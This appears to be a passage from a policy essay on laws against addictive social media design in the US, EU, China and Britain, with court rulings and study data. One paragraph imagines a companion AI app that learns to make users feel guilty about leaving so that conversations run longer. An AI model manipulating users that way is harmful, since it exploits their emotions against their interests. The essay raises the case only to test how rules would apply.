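| Parental consent for personalized feeds | Not blocked | NetChoice had not shown how each member's algorithm works |
| Private accounts by default | Not blocked | The setting applies whatever a message contains, and it serves minors' mental health |
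| Age checks | Too early to decide | The attorney general had not yet written the rules |
| Limits on notifications | Blocked | Other kinds of website could still send notifications |
| Hidden like counts | Blocked | The setting restricts speech with a particular content |
| Yearly statistics on minors' use | Blocked | The state would be compelling companies to speak |

Clear wording was not enough to save a provision. The notification limits were blocked in court, even though an engineer could comply with them using only a clock and a calendar. So was the provision on like counts, which names a single number on the screen. The restriction on feeds, which applies to thousands of different systems, survived. Davila objected to where the legislature had drawn the line on notifications, because a phone that buzzes at 2 a.m. wakes a child whichever company sent the notification.

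The feed restriction survived partly because it is broad. NetChoice had brought a *facial challenge*, which asks a court to strike down a provision in all its applications. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that such a challenger must set out the full range of a law's applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. NetChoice did not disclose which platforms it thought the feed restriction covered. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) welcomes this as the end of courts granting broad relief on little evidence, and notes that the court thought the burden might often be nearly impossible to meet.

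The *Harvard Law Review* comment objects that the judges did not ask for such a record on like counts, apparently because they could picture Instagram's hearts. It argues that this rewards bad drafting. Had the legislature written "feedback" instead of "the number of likes or other forms of feedback", NetChoice might have had to document every kind of feedback on every service, and the provision might have survived. If that reading is right, drafters in the western states have a legal reason to be less specific than the subject allows, even though companies need specific rules in order to comply. The advantage of vaguer wording may not last, since a company can still sue over the law's effect on its own product.

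Meta, TikTok and Google, together with its subsidiary YouTube, sued California in separate complaints on 13 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025). They argued that the law restricts their speech, because choosing and ordering posts is a form of editing. On 5 August 2026, Davila (2026) rejected their request for an injunction in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, which covered parental consent, the one-hour default and the default feed without personalization.

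*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the main passages of Judge Davila's ruling. Davila accepted that a company expresses a value judgment when it removes posts about self-harm, but he called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows someone cat videos because its software predicts that the person will watch them, whether or not anyone at the company approves of them.

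That description fits the probabilities in the ranking formula better than the weights. The probabilities are predictions about the user, so "mirror" is a fair word for them, but the company chooses the weights. When Facebook made a comment count for far more than a like, its staff were choosing what kind of activity to promote. An appeals court could view the same formula as a form of editing.

The reasoning is weakest for the well-being feed. A company that ranks posts by what it believes is good for teenagers is making the kind of value judgment that Davila treated as expressive. SB 976 forbids that feed along with the rest, so the definition covers a harmless design that may also have the best constitutional claim to an exemption. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the three companies runs such a feed, so the question has not come up.

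California's own example at a hearing in June was also an awkward fit. According to Stanciuc, it concerned a girl who passed out after her feed showed her a "blackout challenge" video. One dangerous video can do that to someone who uses the app for five minutes a week, so the example isn't evidence about compulsive use, though it is a reason to care about what recommenders show children.

The companies appealed. Davila refused to suspend the law during the appeal because they had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports that on 10 September they asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend it. The earlier panel had declined to decide whether personalized feeds are speech, so the appeal could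 settle that question for the western states.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that the definition is unconstitutionally vague. According to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Case Note*, an industry-side summary, the panel thought a service might have difficulty telling whether the law covers a feed built from the pages a user follows, but did not think this made the exemption vague. A rule about data can therefore be hard to apply in borderline cases and still give fair notice.

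### New York and California's second law

New York passed a similar law a few months before California. Its Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, also defines an addictive feed by the use of information about the user and lets parents consent. It is narrower than California's law because it has no one-hour default and its ban on night-time notifications covers only those about an addictive feed.

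The Act applies to services that offer such a feed as a significant part of what they do, and it takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general publishes final rules. In September 2025, Attorney General Letitia James proposed rules that would treat addictive feeds as a significant part of a service if its users spend at least 20% of their time there on them.

The percentage threshold is easy to apply to a usage log, but it measures the share of time spent on recommended content, while a parent would worry about the amount. If teenagers spend five hours a day on a messaging app and 15% of that time on its video feed, they watch for 45 minutes, yet the rule doesn't cover the app. A small hobby forum where people spend ten minutes a day, three of them on recommended posts, is at 30% and has to check ages. A company near the threshold could also lower its share by moving some other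 activity into the same app. A second threshold in minutes would exempt the hobby forum, but it would be another number to defend.

California went further on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed AB 1709, which bars services from offering addictive features to anyone under 16 from 1 January 2027. The Associated Press's *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (2026) lists the features as addictive feeds, endless scrolling and autoplayed videos. Services may still give younger users accounts without these features, according to Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that supported the bill. A California Assembly committee's analysis, apparently of the same bill, calls the bill's definition of a covered platform "virtually identical" to wording in SB 976.

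For under-16s, the second law closes part of the gap that the fourth feed exposed. The endless stream of popular videos would be unlawful because the law names scrolling and autoplay. The chronological feed of friends' posts would also be unlawful until it had an end. The second law depends less on what the company does with data and more on what appears on the screen, so an outsider can check compliance more easily.

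The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued while the bill was before the legislature that it was broad enough to amount to a full ban on social media for teenagers (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). The law still allows teenagers to have accounts, but it could amount to a ban in practice if companies find it cheaper to turn young users away than to build them a separate product. Meta said in a statement quoted by the Associated Press that it would have to remove the features or cut off thousands of teenagers.

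Google, Meta and TikTok each sued in the first week of November 2026, citing the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. According to KQED's *AI Toy Ban, Age Gates*, the challenges were unresolved on 7 December and the rules were still due to start on 1 January.

### Limits on hours

A limit on time avoids any argument about which features matter. The table lists the main examples.

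| Law | Who | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| China, online games, 2019 | Under 18 | 90 minutes a day, 3 hours on public holidays, nothing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. |
| China, online games, 2021 | Under 18 | 8 p.m. to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays |
| California, SB 976 | Under 18 | 1 hour a day on addictive feeds |
| Virginia, SB 854 | Under 16 | 1 hour a day on each social media service |
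| EU, proposed KIDS Act | 3 to 12 | 1 hour a day on child-friendly video services |
| EU, proposed KIDS Act | 13 and 14 | 1 hour a day on a restricted social media account |

Unlike the Chinese limits, the American limits are defaults that a parent can change. The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026, but it is still a draft. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Act would let children open their own accounts from age 15 and, for everyone under 18, would remove infinite scroll, night-time notifications and feeds based on tracking.

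The laws differ in how they count the hour. Virginia counts it separately for each app, so a 14-year-old could spend five hours a day across five apps without exceeding any limit, but would need a parent's permission to spend 70 minutes on one app talking to a grandparent. A limit across all services would fix this, but somebody would have to track children from one company to the next, which would create a new record of what they do.

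Virginia's limit was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. NetChoice sued, and early that year Patricia Tolliver Giles, a federal judge, issued a preliminary injunction blocking the limit. Giles accepted that protecting young people from the addictive side of social media is a compelling aim, but found the limit badly matched to it. For example, a child could not finish watching a church service longer than an hour on YouTube, but could watch an equally long religious programme on a streaming service. The same kind of objection defeated California's notification limits.

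Limits on hours also may not reduce heavy use, even when a state enforces them firmly. The largest test is *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), by David Zendle and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They obtained playtime records from Unity, whose software runs many mobile games, covering more than seven billion hours of play in China before and after the limits of November 2019. They counted play as heavy if an account was active for more than four hours a day on at least six days of a week, then compared how often this happened in the two periods.

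Heavy play did not fall after the limits took effect. An account was 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week as it had been before. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance to disregard any increase smaller than a doubling, so they do not conclude that the limits backfired. An analysis of the stricter 2021 rules gave a similar result.

The main weakness is that the records did not include ages. The limits applied only to minors, but the accounts belonged to people of all ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children. Suppose that minors made up 20% of heavy players before the limits and that the limits halved their number. If adults' heavy play changed by a factor of a, the overall change would be

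0.8 × a + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8a + 0.1

For this to equal 1.14, a must be 1.3. Adults' heavy play would have had to rise by 30% within a few months to hide such a large effect among minors. That is possible, but it would need an explanation. If the limits had cut minors' heavy play by only 10%, the overall figure would have dropped by just two percentage points, and an ordinary seasonal change among adults could have hidden it.

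The data have other gaps. They cover more than two billion accounts, more than the population of China, so many people must have had several. Someone who played for three hours on each of two accounts would not have counted as heavy. Unity's records also leave out much of the market, as stated in the paper's title, and heavy play may have fallen in the games of large publishers with stricter identity checks. The study had no comparison group of players unaffected by the limits.

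China's games industry association gave a more favorable account in November 2022, reporting that more than three-quarters of minors were playing for less than three hours a week. Its members had a strong incentive to tell the government that its policy had worked, and children who borrow a grandparent's account would appear in company records as adults. The study by Zendle and colleagues means that a legislature cannot cite the strictest regime in the world as evidence that time limits work, though the study does not prove that they fail.

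A default that someone can switch off will probably be less effective than a firm limit. Adults in the Digital Addiction experiment often extended even the limits they had chosen for themselves. Parents may enforce a child's limits more consistently than people enforce their own, or they may grow tired of being asked for more time.

If a drafter wants to regulate time, the hour of the day seems better to regulate than the daily total. Facebook users with problematic use had a larger share of their sessions between midnight and 4 a.m., and Ahmed and colleagues found more regret at night. A curfew is as easy to check as a daily cap, and it wouldn't restrict someone who spends two hours in the afternoon talking to distant friends. It would still stop a teenager from talking to a friend at 1 a.m. when one of them is in a crisis, but SB 976's exemption for private messages would handle that case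 well.

### The precedent of slot machines

Britain has regulated the design of online slot games since 2021 without diagnosing the people who play them. The Gambling Commission, which licenses operators, requires at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one spin and the start of the next. It bans autoplay, so players must start each spin themselves. Operators must also show players how long they have played and how much they have lost. The Commission also bans celebratory effects for a return that is no larger than the stake. A player who bets £1 and gets 40p back has lost 60p, but many games used to play music and flash lights when this happened.

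The minimum spin time limits how fast a player can lose money. If t is the time per spin in seconds, s the stake, and h the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average, then

maximum expected loss per hour = (3,600 / t) × s × h

With a £1 stake and a house edge of 5%, a game that takes 1.5 seconds per spin allows 2,400 spins an hour, with an expected loss of £120. At 2.5 seconds per spin, the figures are 1,440 spins and £72. A rule requiring the slower speed protects every player to the same degree, whether or not they would meet the criteria for gambling disorder.

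The change would achieve little if players responded by raising their stakes, because a player who moves from £1 to £1.67 is back at £120. The Commission's own assessment of the changes reported that play had become less intense and found no sign that players were betting more to compensate. This is encouraging, but the assessment compared the periods before and after the changes, and other things also changed for gamblers in those years, including the end of pandemic restrictions. Less intense play also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people are in serious trouble. Britain has since limited the stake directly, to £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24.

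The ban on false celebrations is the best-drafted rule in the set because it is exact and prohibits almost nothing harmless. The only test is whether the return exceeds the stake, which the software can already determine. It is also hard to think of a player who would, on reflection, miss a feature that only makes a loss feel like a win.

Few features of a feed are as easy to target with a rule as those of a slot machine. A minimum pause between videos would be easy to require, and it might give people time to decide whether they want another one. But the loss from an unwanted video has no price, so nobody can calculate how much a two-second pause would save. Autoplay is a clearer target because it removes that decision, which is the harm a regulator suspects, although it also helps someone who is cooking and has no free hand. A rule about slot machines also raises few free-speech questions,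 while almost any rule a US state imposes on feeds will be challenged in court.

Another advantage of the British arrangement over SB 976 is that the regulator can rewrite the rules, which are technical standards. When the Commission wanted to slow down other casino games, it extended the ban on autoplay and set a minimum of five seconds per game from January 2025, without a new Act of Parliament. California needed a second statute to cover endless scrolling. Companies change their feeds every few weeks, so a list of forbidden features that only a legislature can amend will usually be out of date.

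A regulator with that power would need a standard for adding features to the list, or it would tend to ban whatever had most recently been in the news. It could require a randomized experiment like the one already suggested for autoplay, adding a feature only if the experiment counted against it and removing the feature if a repeat did not confirm the result. The regulator could use the same procedure to exempt the well-being feed, or to end an exemption for the endless stream of popular videos. Companies would still have a plain list to check their products against.

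## Writing a rule that names a purpose or an effect

A law that lists forbidden features covers only designs that its drafters have already seen. Some legislators have therefore tried to forbid the harm itself, or the aim of causing it, and leave companies to work out which designs must change. Such a law has to define the harm, which a list of features avoids, and small differences in wording change whom the law protects.

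### American definitions of addictive use

California tried this two years before SB 976 with AB 2408 (2022), which would have barred large platforms from using any design or feature that they knew, or with reasonable care should have known, caused children to become addicted. For a child to count as addicted, their use had to indicate preoccupation, withdrawal, or difficulty in stopping or cutting down, despite a desire to do so. It also had to cause physical, mental, emotional, developmental or material harm.

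This is close to the clinicians' combination of impaired control and impairment, but the bill did not say how severe the harm had to be. Prosecutors could have sought up to $250,000 per violation. A platform could have protected itself by auditing its features every quarter and correcting, within 30 days, any that posed more than a trivial risk. The Assembly passed the bill, but a Senate committee shelved it in August 2022.

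The Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill first introduced in 2022, has changed how it describes compulsive use. The 2022 version would have required platforms to act in a minor's "best interests" and to prevent "addiction-like behaviors", which it did not define. In 2024 its sponsors replaced that phrase with "compulsive usage", meaning any response "stimulated by external factors" that causes repetitive behavior reasonably likely to lead to psychological distress, loss of control, anxiety or depression. The 2025 Senate text, S. 1748, redefined the term as "persistent and repetitive use" of a platform that "significantly impacts one or more major life activities", such as sleeping, learning, socializing or working.

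The four teenagers in this table are invented.

| Teenager | AB 2408 | Federal bill, 2024 | Federal bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happily spends two hours a day with distant friends, most of whom she met online | No | No | Arguably yes |
| Is online at 3 a.m., has tried to stop, and falls asleep in class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has tried and failed to cut down, but sleeps well and does well at school | Probably not | Yes | No |
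| Barely sleeps, and sees no reason to cut down | No | Yes | Yes |

The definitions agree only on the second teenager. AB 2408 misses the fourth because she doesn't want to use the service less, though people in serious trouble often don't. The 2024 definition includes the third because a likely loss of control is enough by itself. The 2025 definition drops loss of control and requires only a significant "impact", which can be good or bad, so it could include the first teenager, whose social life has changed. A court would probably read "impact" as damage, but the drafters could have avoided the question by writing "impairs".

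The 2025 text requires a platform to take reasonable care in designing its features to prevent patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage. The duty applies only if a reasonable person would agree that the harm was foreseeable and that the feature contributed to it. The Senate passed the 2024 text 91 to 3 as part of a larger bill, but the House never voted on it, and neither chamber had passed the 2025 text by the end of that year. A House bill with the same name, introduced in December 2025, replaces the duty of care with a requirement to maintain policies against a shorter list of harms that omits compulsive usage.

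### When a court finds the words too vague

In 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on wording of this kind in another California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, passed in 2022. The Act barred companies from using a child's personal information in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental to the physical health, mental health, or well-being of a child". It also barred them from using *dark patterns* (manipulative interface designs) to lead children into any action with that effect. Other provisions allowed some uses of children's data only if a company could show a compelling reason why the use was in "the best interests of children".

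The Ninth Circuit's 2026 opinion on the Design Code, from a different panel than the SB 976 ruling, keeps all of these provisions blocked on vagueness grounds alone. The trial judge had thought that NetChoice, which also brought this case, was unlikely to win a facial challenge to them on free-speech grounds.

A law is unconstitutionally vague if it doesn't give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to understand what it prohibits, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply the test more strictly when a law affects speech. California argued that "materially detrimental" has a plain meaning, and gave the examples of using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. The judges called these extreme cases and thought "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings" posed the harder questions, which the Act left unanswered. This makes a rule on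 compulsive use harder to draft, because lost sleep is one of the most common harms of compulsive use.

The judges also objected to the words "a child", because a company with millions of young users might be liable for the reaction of any one of them. Suppose a new feature costs one child in 100,000 a night's sleep, and the service has a million child users. The chance that nobody loses a night's sleep is

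(1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.005%

so the company can be practically certain that the feature will harm someone. The penalty for a negligent violation is up to $2,500 per affected child, which comes to $25,000 for the ten children one would expect. But if the feature also costs 5% of the children ten minutes of sleep, and the attorney general considers ten minutes material, the penalty could reach $125 million. The company would be liable for either sum depending on how an official understood one adverb.

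California borrowed "best interests" from family law, where judges have used the phrase for decades. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the phrase is clear there, because a family judge examines one child's circumstances with a full record. A company, however, has to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service. A phrase that is clear in family court can therefore be unclear in a rule for companies.

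Finally, California argued that the words "reason to know" fixed the problem, because a company only had to act on what it already knew. The judges answered that knowing the facts helps only if it is clear which facts matter. A company might know exactly how much sleep its average user loses because of a feature and still not know whether that amount is "material".

The ruling is preliminary, and it rejected NetChoice's broader attacks, including one on the definition of which services the Act covers. Its reasoning still helps in judging the other American definitions. AB 2408 would probably have done poorly by that standard because it included any "emotional" harm. The 2025 federal text is better because it refers to patterns of use instead of a single child's reaction, and because it names sleep among the activities that matter. Its phrase "major life activities" comes from the Americans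 with Disabilities Act, so courts have interpreted it many times. But disability cases, like custody cases, concern one person with a full record, and a judge could raise the same objection to applying the phrase to a whole user base. "Significantly" could also cause as much trouble as "materially".

### Objective or effect in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act tries to cover both purpose and effect. Article 5(1)(a), in force since February 2025, bans an AI system only if all of the following are true:

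- it uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones;
- it has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- it thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The words "or the effect" seem to relieve a regulator of proving intent, but the word "purposefully" restores some of that burden. The ban also fits a feed of short videos poorly. Someone who scrolls for an hour longer than planned may know what they are doing and be unable to stop, so they have not necessarily lost the ability to make an informed decision.

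Article 5(1)(b) fits better, at least for children. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again with the objective or effect of distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It does not require a manipulative technique or an impaired decision.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give an example very close to compulsive use, in which an AI system in a game studies each child's behaviour and gives out unpredictable, personalized rewards to encourage excessive play. The guidelines list lost sleep, poor concentration and poor school results among the possible harms. They also explain that the manipulation ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, so the ban is not limited to the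 company's stated target. However, the guidelines do not bind courts, and the example is an easy case because the imaginary company designed its game to be highly addictive. It is harder to apply the ban to a video feed whose designers wanted people to enjoy themselves, which is a far more common case.

Article 8 of China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms prohibits providers from setting up models that induce users to become addicted or to spend excessively. "Induce" can describe either an aim or a result, and the rules do not specify which. The draft measures on human-like AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 name a purpose more clearly. They would prohibit providers from making it a *design goal* to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or induce addiction and dependence.

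Suppose a company describes its companion app as a cure for loneliness and trains it to lengthen conversations, and the app learns to make users feel guilty about leaving. A ban on designing for dependence might not cover this app. The company's stated goal is to relieve loneliness, and training for longer conversations is not quite training for dependence, since users can welcome long conversations. The dependence appears only in the behaviour the app learned.

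Chinese regulators can tolerate this uncertainty more easily than American ones, because companies in China cannot ask a court to strike down a rule as unconstitutionally vague. The agencies narrow a rule's meaning later through enforcement campaigns. In November 2024, for example, they told platforms in a notice not to push highly similar content to get users hooked. Regulators can check for similar content more easily than for addiction, but a varied feed can still keep a child up all night.

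### Regulating risk without a definition

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being. It does not define addiction or ban any amount of use. The DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) points out that the Act refers to addiction only in the explanatory text before its articles, which mentions interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions".

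A regulator enforcing such a duty examines what the company did before it examines the users. It can ask whether the company looked for signs of compulsive use, what it found, and whether its response was likely to help. A platform can fail this test even if nobody agrees on where compulsive use begins.

The Commission used this method against TikTok. In February 2026 it preliminarily found the company in breach over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalized recommender system. It drew on research linking a constant supply of new rewards to compulsive behaviour and weaker self-control. It also thought TikTok had disregarded important indicators in its own data, including how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. Among TikTok's safeguards, it found that the screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss and that the parental controls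 required time and skill from parents. TikTok rejected the findings.

The choice of indicators is sensible, since night-time use was also associated with problematic use in the Facebook survey, but it is only a clue. A teenager may be awake at 2 a.m. because of the app, or may open the app because of insomnia. This matters less for a duty to assess risk than for a diagnosis, since the alleged failure is that TikTok did not investigate properly. The same evidence gives less support to the Commission's suggested remedy, which is for TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. Someone would have to test these changes to know whether they would reduce compulsive use.

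In July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta as well. The South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) lists the same four features that the Commission had held against TikTok. Neither finding is final. The companies can examine the evidence, reply and offer changes, and only a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) still described the TikTok finding as preliminary more than seven months after the Commission issued it.

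The slow pace is a drawback of leaving out the definition, as Kaplow's analysis of standards would predict. A large platform can afford to argue for years over whether its mitigation was "reasonable, proportionate and effective" while its users are still using the old design.

### "Addictive design" in the two EU proposals

The Commission has since proposed two laws that name the problem directly, though neither has been enacted. The KIDS Act of 17 September 2026 would protect minors, and the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November would protect consumers of all ages. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the term "addictive design" has never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

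| | KIDS Act, Article 9 | Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Users under 18, and anyone whose age the service has not established | All consumers |
| Legal test | Design or operation intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use | Features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use |
| Features named | Autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks; notifications that pull minors back; rewards for posting or livestreaming; pressure to return or lose benefits | Autoplay; uninterrupted scrolling; engagement streaks; some AI interactions |
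| Main consequence | The service must not work this way | The user must be able to turn the feature off |

The KIDS Act's test is broad. "Intended or likely" lets a regulator rely on either purpose or effect, so a company can break the rule even if its internal documents show no intent to hook children, or if it tried to hook them and failed. "Likely to encourage" doesn't require that anyone has been harmed. The test also lists "excessive" as an alternative to "compulsive", so it could cover long hours of use by a teenager who has full control over that use.

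A similar phrase helps decide which services fall under the Act's minimum age of 15 for opening an account alone. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* ("The planned EU KIDS Act") that the limit applies to services with at least one risky feature, such as livestreaming to strangers, profile-based recommendations, or a design that gives incentives for heavy use. The vagueness of "heavy use" makes little difference in practice, because every large platform has at least one of these features and a regulator can nearly always rely on an easier criterion. The Commission could also add to the list through *delegated acts*, which are binding rules it adopts under powers granted by a law.

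The Digital Fairness Act replaces the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and adds a chapter of specific digital duties. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), any breach of that chapter automatically counts as unfair, so an authority would not have to show, for example, that a missing off switch changed anyone's behaviour. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cross-border cases. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the law enters into force.

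Another change in the proposal may matter more for compulsive use than Article 17. As Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the proposal confirms that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". EU consumer law has long treated a practice as potentially unfair if it leads people to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. Watching another video could now be such a decision. An authority could compare users with and without autoplay to measure how many extra minutes it produces, and would not have to decide whether anyone is addicted.

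But a test based on single decisions can miss harm that builds up, as it does over Bao's one-minute clips. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), written before the proposal, argued more generally that addictive design wears users down over time, so rules about individual decisions are not enough to deal with it.

Article 17 has critics on opposing sides. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that technology companies help fund, calls addictive design a "made-up category". ITIF (2026) objects that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder, that the Commission had no clinical evidence that such design features cause addiction, and that defining these features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use is circular. It argues that books and television might also be addictive by that definition.

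The objection about evidence is the strongest of these, since few experiments have isolated the effect of particular features. The lack of an official diagnosis is a weaker objection, because a legislature can regulate a product that makes people lose sleep against their own wishes without one. The comparison with books is also flawed because Article 17 names features. A novel does not start its sequel automatically, although a streaming service may start the next episode of a television series.

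Digital rights groups think the proposal is too weak. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered turning attention-maximizing features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), fears a repeat of cookie banners, with inconvenient settings annoying people until politicians weaken the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt into such features. People who answer a consultation and already want action are not typical consumers, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public wants.

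The Digital Addiction experiment provides better evidence for the criticism. Few participants had used a limiting app before, but most set limits once researchers guided them through it. People may well want less autoplay and still never open the settings menu, so an off switch would help them much more if the service had to offer it prominently, perhaps at the end of a long session.

Article 10 of the proposal bans interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether, if autoplay does this, a company could escape liability by pointing to the off switch that Article 17 requires. Adding a sentence that says compliance with one article does not excuse a breach of the other would settle the question.

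EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), published before the proposal, suggested different wording, which would presume a design unfair if it removes "disengagement cues" or uses emotional profiling. A disengagement cue is anything that prompts people to stop, such as the bottom of a page or the end of an episode. An engineer could understand this wording much more easily than "excessive use", and it comes closer to describing how harm happens than a list of product features does. The engineer would still need to know how many cues are enough.

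### Proving a purpose or measuring an effect

A ban on a purpose gives companies fair notice, at least in principle, because they can know what they are trying to do. But a company's purpose is hard to prove. Most companies, like Facebook in 2018, want more activity rather than compulsive use. A law that applies only when compulsive use is the company's actual goal will therefore catch almost no companies except those that put that goal in writing, and lawyers will advise their clients not to do so.

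Legislators can lower this burden by asking what a company knew. Suppose a company runs an experiment, sees that a feature increases minors' use between midnight and 4 a.m., and launches it anyway. Its aim may have been growth, but it went ahead despite evidence of a likely harm. A knowledge test covers this conduct, but it also gives companies a reason to stop running such experiments. Defending the Design Code, California told the Ninth Circuit, "When a business lacks knowledge of any harm, the restriction does not apply." A company could therefore try to avoid the restriction by not looking for harm. AB 2408 addressed this problem by including what a platform "should have known", and the Digital Services Act does so by requiring research.

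A ban on an effect avoids arguments about motive, but someone has to measure the effect. Suppose that autoplay raises the share of minors who use a service compulsively from 3% to 3.3%. On a service with 10 million young users, that is 30,000 more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, a randomized experiment needs, in each group, about

7.85 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.003² ≈ 53,000 users

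if it can identify every case perfectly. With a screening test that has the error rates from the Nanchang study, the measured shares would be about 18.5% and 18.7%, and each group would need roughly 400,000 users, mainly because the false positives make the result much noisier.

A large platform can run an experiment of that size, but a small one cannot, and a regulator would need the platform's help. An effect test is therefore most practical for the biggest services, where small effects also hurt the most people. But the company holds the evidence and will not volunteer results that show a breach. Lawmakers who use an effect test should also require companies to run the experiments and hand over the results.

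The word "likely", which appears in the AI Act and the KIDS Act, reduces what an authority has to prove. The authority can rely on experiments at other companies or on what researchers know about similar features. But a company could argue that those findings do not apply to its product, for example because its version of autoplay has longer pauses or different content. Naming the best-studied features in the law, as the KIDS Act does, should shorten some of these disputes.

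### What later guidance can add

Guidance can make a vague duty usable. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security". Dreyer calls the provision very indeterminate, and thinks it became clearer only when the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines in the summer of 2025. According to *Digital Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the guidelines recommend disabling streaks, autoplay, push notifications, read receipts and disappearing content by default for children, which an engineer can do without knowing anything about addiction.

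The list came more than a year after the duty took effect, and it isn't binding. A company that follows it has a good argument that it has met the duty, but no guarantee. A company that ignores it can still claim to have met the duty some other way. The KIDS Act would make part of the guidelines binding, which suggests that the Commission found them insufficient.

The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission use delegated acts, which are binding, to update both the Act's blacklist of deceptive designs and its rules on addictive features. Sibony and colleagues welcome this and would extend the power to unfair offline practices. But the EU treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a law for Parliament and the governments of the member states. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether new outright bans on deceptive designs count as essential elements. Adding a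 new kind of streak to Article 17 by delegated act would probably be allowed, but defining "compulsive" for the first time might not be, because the rest of the article depends on that definition.

In the United States, a federal court hearing a facial challenge to a state law must consider any narrower reading that a state court or the enforcing agency has offered. A state attorney general could therefore help save a vague statute by adopting precise regulations before anyone sues. Guidance that does not bind the agency helps less, since the next attorney general can ignore it. The 2025 version of the Kids Online Safety Act would have the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance on features that increase minors' use, but that guidance would not bind the agency.

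Even binding guidance usually becomes precise by naming features, as the European guidelines do. This gives engineers clear notice about autoplay and streaks, but an engineer with a new, unlisted design still has to guess what "excessive" means.

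## Proving in court that a design caused the harm

In a lawsuit over a product's design, a jury hears what the company built and what happened to the people who used it, then decides whether the company should pay. In March 2026, juries in Santa Fe and Los Angeles decided such cases against social media companies on consecutive days.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old Californian whom court papers call K.G.M., started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She testified that as a child she was on social media all day, and her lawyers argued that this worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. Her lawyers blamed features the companies built, including endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications, like counts and beauty filters, rather than particular posts.

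The jury found Meta and YouTube liable on 25 March, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. Jurors had considered two claims against each company:

| Claim | What the jury had to decide |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Was the company negligent in designing or operating its service, and was this a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? |
| Failure to warn | Did the company know, or should it have known, that the service was dangerous for minors? Did it fail to warn them adequately, and was this a substantial factor in the harm? |

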